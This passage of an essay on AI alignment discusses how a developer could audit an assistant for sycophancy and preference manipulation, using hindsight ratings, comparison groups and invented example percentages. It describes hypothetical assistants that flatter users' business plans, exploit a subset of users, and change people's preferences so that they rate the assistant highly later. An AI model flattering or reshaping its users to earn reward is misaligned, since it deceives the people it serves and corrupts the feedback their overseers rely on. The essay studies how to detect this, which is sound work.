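A developer could combine several of these methods. Suppose it recruits people who, like Owen, are planning a small business. A random half discuss their plans with the assistant for six weeks, and the other half use no AI. For every plan, the developer prepares one answer that praises it and one that goes through the costs.

The assistant's users choose between the two answers on the first day. They choose again after an accountant with no ties to the developer gives them realistic costs and they learn that the assistant praises most plans. They choose a third time at the end. The comparison group also gets the accountant's figures but sees the answers only at the end, so the answers can't influence them before then. The table shows invented percentages of people choosing praise.

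| Users on day one | Users given the facts | Users after six weeks | No-AI group after six weeks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | The assistant made no difference |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | A false belief raised the first rating |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | A passing reaction raised it |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | Using the assistant had a lasting effect |
| 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | The facts stopped mattering, or the assistant talked people round |

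Full agreement, as in the first row, wouldn't prove that the choice was sound. Both groups might lack the same fact, or the praising answers might be better written. The developer could check the second possibility by adding badly written praise and well-written criticism.

To check whether a drop after disclosure is just annoyance at the assistant, the developer could give some users only the accountant's figures. A later drop is ambiguous because people may have reflected or just lost interest in the café. Agreement with the comparison group, however, makes a passing reaction more likely. The developer should also follow individual users, allowing for the wavering that Keswani and colleagues found without any AI involved.

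The fourth row is the hardest to interpret because the audit can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The assistant may have worn down people's caution, or people may have learned from six weeks of encouragement that they needed confidence more than arithmetic.

The developer can now check the learned objective. Suppose the reward model scores praise 0.405 points above criticism, which predicts that 60% of people will choose praise. If only 30% choose it once they know the facts, praise should score about 0.85 points lower than criticism, so training is pushing in the wrong direction. In the fourth row, the reward model's scores match the users' choices but not the comparison group's. A reward model that passes could still reward a habit that tends to accompany good answers, as it did with the word "AI", so the developer must repeat the audit on the trained model's answers.

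The study would also need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably tell 60% from 55%. Even a study that large would provide little evidence about the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit, because each group would contain only about 32 of them.

### When the later judge has changed

The most serious objection to asking for ratings in hindsight is that the AI may have already changed the person giving them. If Alice looks back on her year with all the facts, she sees an easier life and rates the assistant highly. Asking her at the end scores the assistant by her final preferences, and that objective rewarded converting Bob even with a single step.

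The mathematics behind RLHS avoids this by assumption. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison made after $N$ steps differs from a comparison of the full outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the limit falls from 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50, so waiting longer is always better. But the proof uses the same preferences at every step. Suppose the AI's influence on the person adds an error of 0.02 per step. The total is then about 3.3 after 10 steps, 0.9 after 37 and 2.0 after 100, and beyond a certain point waiting makes the rating worse. Finding that point would require knowing how quickly the AI changes people, which is part of what the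 ratings were supposed to reveal.

Hindsight therefore corrects false beliefs much better than it corrects altered wants. A café's accounts will look the same to Owen however much praise he has heard. Alice has no similar check, because the result she is judging is her own contentment.

One reply is to bring in information that the AI hasn't shaped. An accountant or a doctor can correct what the assistant said and fill in what it left out. Another model from the same company is a weaker safeguard, since it may share the assistant's errors. Independent information helps a lot when someone's new preference depends on a mistake, but Alice could listen to her doctor and still not change her mind.

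Another method is to keep the assistant's influence reversible, which could be tested by having people spend a few weeks without the assistant before rating it. If Alice's old concern came back, that would suggest her indifference had depended on the nightly soothing. If it didn't, she might have changed for good reasons or been changed too thoroughly to recover. A few weeks may also be too short, since the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had only partly faded after a month. Keeping influence reversible helps more with limiting the damage from a mistaken judgment than with showing which preference is right.

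Comparison groups are the best of these replies for detecting changes in what people want, because they don't depend on the changed person's judgment. But they measure an average effect, so they can't show what Alice herself would have wanted. Their members may have unhealthy habits of their own, and as assistants spread, it will get harder to find people who have never used one but otherwise resemble those who have.

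Liang and colleagues did not test another possible use of simulation. Simulated outcomes don't require anyone to wait, so a developer could describe the contented, unhealthy life to Alice in January, before the assistant's soothing had changed her, and ask whether she would want it. She might misjudge what that life would be like, though, and always following her January answer would lead to reward lock-in.

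With these precautions, a developer could be fairly confident that Owen's first rating was a mistake. For Alice, the developer could establish that the assistant had changed her and that she still approved after hearing the facts and spending time away. Her January and December answers might both be informed and sincere, and the developer could not choose between them by collecting more ratings from either date.
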